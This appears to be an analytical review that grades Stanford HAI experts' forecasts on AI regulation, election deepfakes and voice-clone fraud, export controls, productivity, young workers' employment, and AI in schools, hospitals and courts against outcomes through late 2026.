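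Landay predicted that the European Union would settle its AI Act "very soon in 2024" and that the United States would probably see no major regulation that year. Both predictions came true. The first was nearly certain, because European negotiators reached a political agreement on the night of 8 December 2023, the day HAI published his forecast. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Landay had mentioned uncertainty about whether it would affect big American companies. It does, because its duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU.

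His forecast for the United States was also safe because, as he said himself, Congress passes little in an election year. It was correct only for the federal government, since Colorado enacted its ill-fated AI law that May.

A year later, Landay told Stanford HAI that he expected the new Trump administration to "roll some of that back", meaning Biden's executive order, and the EU and a patchwork of states to do more of the regulating. This also *came true*. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. But the rollback was only partial, as Landay had predicted, because the guidance the White House issued to agencies that April kept several of the Biden administration's ideas, including chief AI officers and minimum safeguards for high-impact uses.

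States also passed AI laws. In September 2025, for example, California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Landay didn't anticipate how hard federal politicians would try to stop state regulation. Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. HAI published its 2026 edition four days later, and no contributor mentioned the conflict.

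### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Landay said that voters should watch out in 2024 for videos in which people "say" things they never said, and that there would "certainly" be more disinformation and deepfakes. There is much better evidence that deepfakes increased than that they caused more harm.

The best-known American case was an audio fake, a January 2024 call in which a cloned Biden voice urged thousands of New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant behind it $6 million. There were many fake videos too, including one in July 2024 in which a cloned Kamala Harris voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire".

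Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some journalists in Venezuela, for instance, used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. They argued that people could have produced material similar to the deceptive half without AI at modest cost, by hiring an impersonator or editing real footage.

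Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute looked more directly at the effect on election results. They identified 16 viral AI-generated fakes during the British general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined, but found no sign that these had changed the outcomes. They did find other harm, such as online abuse of the people depicted and confusion about whether genuine material was real.

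Landay's forecast of more deepfakes *came true*. If we read his worry about their harm as a forecast that they would swing elections, it *did not come true*, as far as anyone can tell. Studies like these could miss a small effect in a close race. The evidence better supports his worry about harm in general. Early in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals who had used deepfakes to impersonate the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues on a video call.

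### Voice clones and consumer protection

For 2025, Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at HAI, predicted that criminals would keep using generative AI for scams, especially fake audio of people's voices. This came true. In May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors were trying to get into people's accounts by sending AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior American officials. Soon afterwards, somebody imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice in messages to other politicians.

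The money people lost to cloned voices is much harder to measure. Reported fraud losses were already large when Pfefferkorn wrote. In 2024, the FBI put reported losses from internet crime at $16.6 billion, a third more than the year before, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) put consumers' reported fraud losses at more than $12.5 billion, up by a quarter. These totals cover everything from fake investments to stolen passwords, and a victim may never learn that the voice on the phone was synthetic.

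She also predicted that the Trump administration would take "a lighter hand" in protecting people from these scams. This *partly came true*. The clearest retreat was at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In December 2024 it sued three large banks and the company that runs the payment service Zelle for failing to protect customers from fraud, but it dropped the case in March 2025. The FTC's record was more mixed. It sued a company called Air AI in August 2025 over deceptive claims about its products, but in December it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews.

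Pfefferkorn thought state attorneys general would have a bigger role if the FTC stepped back. They did, although the FTC wasn't the main reason. In August 2025, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Zelle's operator over much the same conduct as in the abandoned federal case. That month, a task force of state attorneys general also warned 37 telephone companies about illegal robocalls. Neither action was specifically about cloned voices, so the evidence is stronger for her view of who would act than for her view of what they would act against.

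The federal government did act on sexual deepfakes. In May 2025, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. None of the 26 entries mentions sexual images, although they are among the most common uses of deepfakes.

### Copyright and sovereignty in 2026

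In Lynch's article for 2026, Landay linked better AI video with "a lot more copyright issues". In February, the Chinese company ByteDance released a video generator called Seedance 2.0. Users soon made clips with famous actors and film characters, and Disney demanded by letter that ByteDance stop using its characters. A few weeks before the release, music publishers had filed a large new suit against Anthropic over song lyrics and sheet music. The provisional verdict is *came true*, but the forecast was fairly safe, since film studios and authors had been suing AI companies for years.

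He made a bolder prediction about AI sovereignty, which he thought would "gain huge steam". He said a country could pursue it by building its own large language model, or by running someone else's on its own chips so that its data never leaves the country.

There was a lot of activity of the first kind. At an international AI summit in New Delhi in February, the Indian startup Sarvam presented models it had trained from scratch. South Korea's government was already running a contest to develop a national model, and in January it eliminated Naver, one of the country's biggest technology companies, partly because Naver's entry used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. That supports Landay's remark that sovereignty "isn't well defined", because a model can be Korean in most respects and still fail the test. His forecast provisionally *came true*, though "huge steam" is not a measurable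 amount.

### The June 2026 export controls

Landay said that countries wanted independence from the American political system as well as from AI companies. No other contributor came as close to anticipating the US government's use of export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) described this as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced AI.

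This export-control directive applied to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it therefore had to switch the models off for everyone, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Americans lost access too, days after Fable's general release.

The episode also shows why the difference between Landay's two kinds of sovereignty matters. A country that had trained its own model, or had a copy of someone else's on its own computers, could have kept using it. Local data centers would not have helped a foreign company that used Claude through Anthropic's service.

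Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Anthropic said the directive didn't specify the national security concerns behind it. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to do so through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

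## Were they right about adoption, productivity and jobs?

Most of the forecasts about the economy came from Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who directs HAI's Digital Economy Lab. He was right that AI would change jobs more often than it eliminated them, though the youngest workers in some occupations may be an exception. Companies adopted AI more slowly than he expected, and nobody has shown that AI explains the recent growth in American productivity.

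### Mass adoption

Brynjolfsson told Stanford HAI that he expected "mass adoption by companies" in 2024. Official figures don't support this. In February 2024, only 5.4% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. A year later, Goldman Sachs put the share of companies using generative AI at about 6%, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

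Workers adopted AI much faster than companies did. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in late 2024 that 23% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and 9% used it every working day. Many probably started without waiting for their employer's decision. The forecast *partly came true*, because use at work had spread widely by the end of the year but most companies had not adopted AI.

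More recent estimates vary widely. In late 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question to cover any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping, and the share of firms reporting that they used AI rose from about 10% to about 17%. A few months later, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which about 70% of firms used AI. Some of the gap comes from firm size. Most American firms are tiny, so a survey that counts every firm equally will find less AI use than one that gives large employers more weight. Executives may also say yes when only a few of their staff use it.

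Use hasn't grown steadily either. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that workplace use fell in some recent surveys. Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, whose survey the lab tracks, found that the share of American workers using generative AI on the job fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% that September.

### Is AI making the economy more productive?

Brynjolfsson also expected adoption to start delivering "some of the productivity benefits" in 2024. American labor productivity, or output per hour worked, grew quickly that year, by 3.2%. Growth then slowed to 2.3% in 2025 and 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

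AI is unlikely to explain much of the 2024 figure. If 6% of firms, employing 6% of workers, had become 10% more productive, national productivity would have risen by only about 0.6%. In the survey by Bick and his colleagues, people who used generative AI said it saved them about 5% of their working hours, though nobody checked whether they got more done. This forecast also *partly came true*, since he promised only "some" benefits and workers reported some, but these don't clearly appear in the national figures.

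By February 2026 Brynjolfsson thought the take-off was visible. He wrote in the *Financial Times* that new data had sharply lowered the estimate of jobs added in 2025, while output had stayed strong, and he estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% that year. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity.

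Brynjolfsson explained this with a pattern he calls the J-curve. Companies that adopt a technology with many uses, such as electricity, first have to retrain staff and reorganize their work. This takes up working hours, but statisticians mostly don't count the resulting know-how as output. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, when the know-how raises output. He argued that the United States was now entering this later "harvest phase".

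Later data gave him less support. The official estimate of productivity growth for 2025 is now 2.3%, well below the 3.2% of the year before, and the annual rate in the last quarter was only 1.2%. His own lab reported no break in the growth of total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labor and capital don't explain. Daniel Rock, who helped develop the J-curve idea, suspects that any effect of AI in the statistics comes from the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is too new to show up. Andrew McAfee, who cofounded a company with both men, reported this in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*.

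Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), thinks the cause is labor hoarding. During the pandemic, many firms kept more workers than they needed because they expected demand to recover. When such firms later cut labor, output per hour rises without any new technology.

CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* tested this by comparing industries. Those that had kept the most surplus labor through 2021 saw the sharpest slowdown in hours worked from 2022 on. None of six measures of AI exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries would slow most. Luck also cited a productivity measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. It grew by just 0.07% in the year to the first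 quarter of 2026.

Luck's comparison of productivity growth across industries stops in 2024, when few firms used AI. It is therefore better evidence about Brynjolfsson's forecast for 2024 than about his claim that the take-off came in 2025.

AI can also raise GDP without making anyone more productive, since building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody later works faster because of it. Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the stock market boom that came with it. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

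### The bet with Robert Gordon

Brynjolfsson can win his best-known bet without settling this argument. He and Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, have staked $400 on whether productivity in American nonfarm businesses will grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. It grew by 1.1% a year in the 2010s. Gordon told Marketplace that smartphones and apps were minor compared with having "trucks instead of horses". He expects AI to help, but much less than electricity or computers did.

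The official index stood at 121.9 in the third quarter of 2026, with 2017 as 100. It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, which implies a starting value of about 105.2. Ten years of growth at 1.8% would bring it to

105.2 × 1.018¹⁰ ≈ 125.7

With three and a quarter years left, the growth Brynjolfsson still needs is

(125.7 ÷ 121.9)^(1/3.25) − 1 ≈ 1% a year

Rounding in the published figures could move this by about a tenth of a percentage point. Even productivity growth at the 2010s rate would therefore probably be enough for him. If productivity keeps growing at 2.1%, the index will pass the target in early 2028, but it would have to stay above the target through the end of 2029.

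Fourteen people on the forecasting site Metaculus together gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance of winning the bet, in the question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*. That looks low, although he could still lose if there is a bad recession or a large revision to the data. The bet's terms don't mention AI, so he could also win if Luck is right about labor hoarding.

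### Jobs and the youngest workers

Brynjolfsson also predicted that in 2024 AI would rarely automate a whole job and would mostly extend what people could do. This came true. The strongest evidence of trouble since then comes from his own study, "Canaries in the Coal Mine".

He and his colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a company that handles pay for one in six American workers. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or speed up. For each age group, they then tracked employment in more-exposed and less-exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

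*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), with results up to June 2026, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. The gap combines a fall of about 11% in the exposed group with growth of about 10% in the other (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), so it isn't the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

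The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. The researchers also found that young people lost ground in work that relies on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that depend on practice. This fits the idea that AI can replace formal education more easily than experience.

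The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap remained when they excluded technology firms or accounted for remote work and rising interest rates. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

A study of Denmark by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard gives a more direct reason to doubt that AI is holding back young workers. If it were, employment should have changed most at firms that encouraged its use. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar employment patterns by age, but according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI. Encouragement is an imperfect measure, since people also use AI without it. By contrast, an American study by Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and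 Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that didn't. The gap for young workers is probably real, but how much of it AI caused is still uncertain.

### Economic dashboards

Brynjolfsson's entry for 2026 predicted "AI economic dashboards" that would track the effects of AI almost as they happened. His own lab launched three on 10 June (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). One updates the Canaries results every month, another monitors for signs of an economic take-off, and the third collects surveys on adoption. Revelio Labs, a workforce analytics company, also publishes a monthly tracker.

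He predicted that such dashboards would appear and be updated monthly. That provisionally *came true*, though he had a good deal of control over whether it did. He also said they would show, by task and occupation, where AI was raising productivity, displacing workers or creating new roles. This *partly came true*. The Canaries dashboard covers more than 730 occupations, but it measures employment rather than productivity and doesn't break jobs down into tasks.

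He was less successful in predicting who would use them. He wrote that executives would check measures of AI exposure "daily alongside revenue dashboards". The provisional verdict is *did not come true*, because the dashboard is monthly and executives would have little reason to check it every day. His prediction that policymakers would use the dashboards to direct training and benefits *cannot be graded* yet. The lab's announcement names policymakers as intended users, but that does not show that they use the dashboards. CSIS noted that the Congressional Budget Office added an assumption about AI to its productivity forecasts in February, but that was four months before the launch.

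He also predicted that arguments about AI's economic impact would "finally" give way to measurement. This part provisionally *did not come true*. Economists have better data, but they still disagree. The lab's first research note lists many studies with conflicting findings about jobs and calls the matter "a subject of active debate".

### Failed projects and a bubble

In Lynch's article for 2026, Landay predicted that more companies would say AI had not raised their productivity, except in areas such as programming and call centers. This provisionally *came true*. More than 80% of firms in a survey by Yotzov and his colleagues reported no effect on either productivity or employment over the previous three years.

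He also expected to hear about "a lot of failed AI projects". This was a fairly safe forecast, because a widely quoted MIT report had said in August 2025 that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots brought no measurable return. The forecast *cannot be graded*, since companies seldom announce their failures and he didn't say how many would be a lot.

Landay expected data center investment to continue in 2026, and it did, at a much higher level than in 2025. But he also said it looked like "a very speculative bubble". Angèle Christin, who studies communication, wrote that the bubble would not necessarily pop but "might not be getting much bigger".

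Investors began to have doubts in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Chip shares fell further, losing a quarter of their value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026). The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187, according to Xinhua.

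That is still about 4% higher than at the end of 2025, so by this rough measure Christin's forecast looks good in December, though it would have looked poor in October. But spending on data centers grew a great deal, so her forecast has provisionally *partly come true*. Landay's remark *cannot be graded*, because he gave no date for a crash and the fall so far is too small to prove there was a bubble.

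### Evidence in schools, hospitals and law firms

Dorottya Demszky, who studies education, predicted that 2025 would bring more AI models made for teaching, along with more skepticism and interest in "what actually works". Her prediction came true. Google and OpenAI both released tools for students that year, and a World Bank team reported promising results from a trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

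The trials reported in 2026 justify her skepticism. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (June 2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of the company's own tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (August 2026) found that Khan Academy produced only small gains, which were similar with and without an AI tutor, and that students seldom used the tutor. Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (October 2026) found that access to an AI tutor at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Having a teacher make sure that students use the tool properly may matter as much as the tool.

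Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, predicted that shared, open benchmarks for medical AI would become mainstream in 2025. This *partly came true*. That May, OpenAI released HealthBench, which tests models on 5,000 health conversations using criteria written by doctors, and Stanford researchers built a broader set of tests called MedHELM. But a hospital can't tell from a good benchmark score whether its own patients will benefit.

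For 2026, Shah predicted that AI companies would tire of hospitals' slow decisions and offer free apps directly to users. This came true in January, when OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records to the chatbot. But OpenAI also launched a product for hospitals that week, so it had not given up on them. Shah's example, OpenEvidence, was already free for doctors when he made the prediction.

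Julian Nyarko, a law professor, thought that law firms and courts might stop asking whether AI can write and start asking "How well, on what, and at what risk?" He expected standard tests of accuracy and citations to become a basic requirement. His prediction *cannot be graded* for now, because law firms rarely publish what they require of software vendors. Courts seem to have a more basic problem in telling whether AI was used at all. In November 2026, Stanford researchers described their attempt to measure how many filings in four state court systems were written with AI, and said that AI use was hard to prove.
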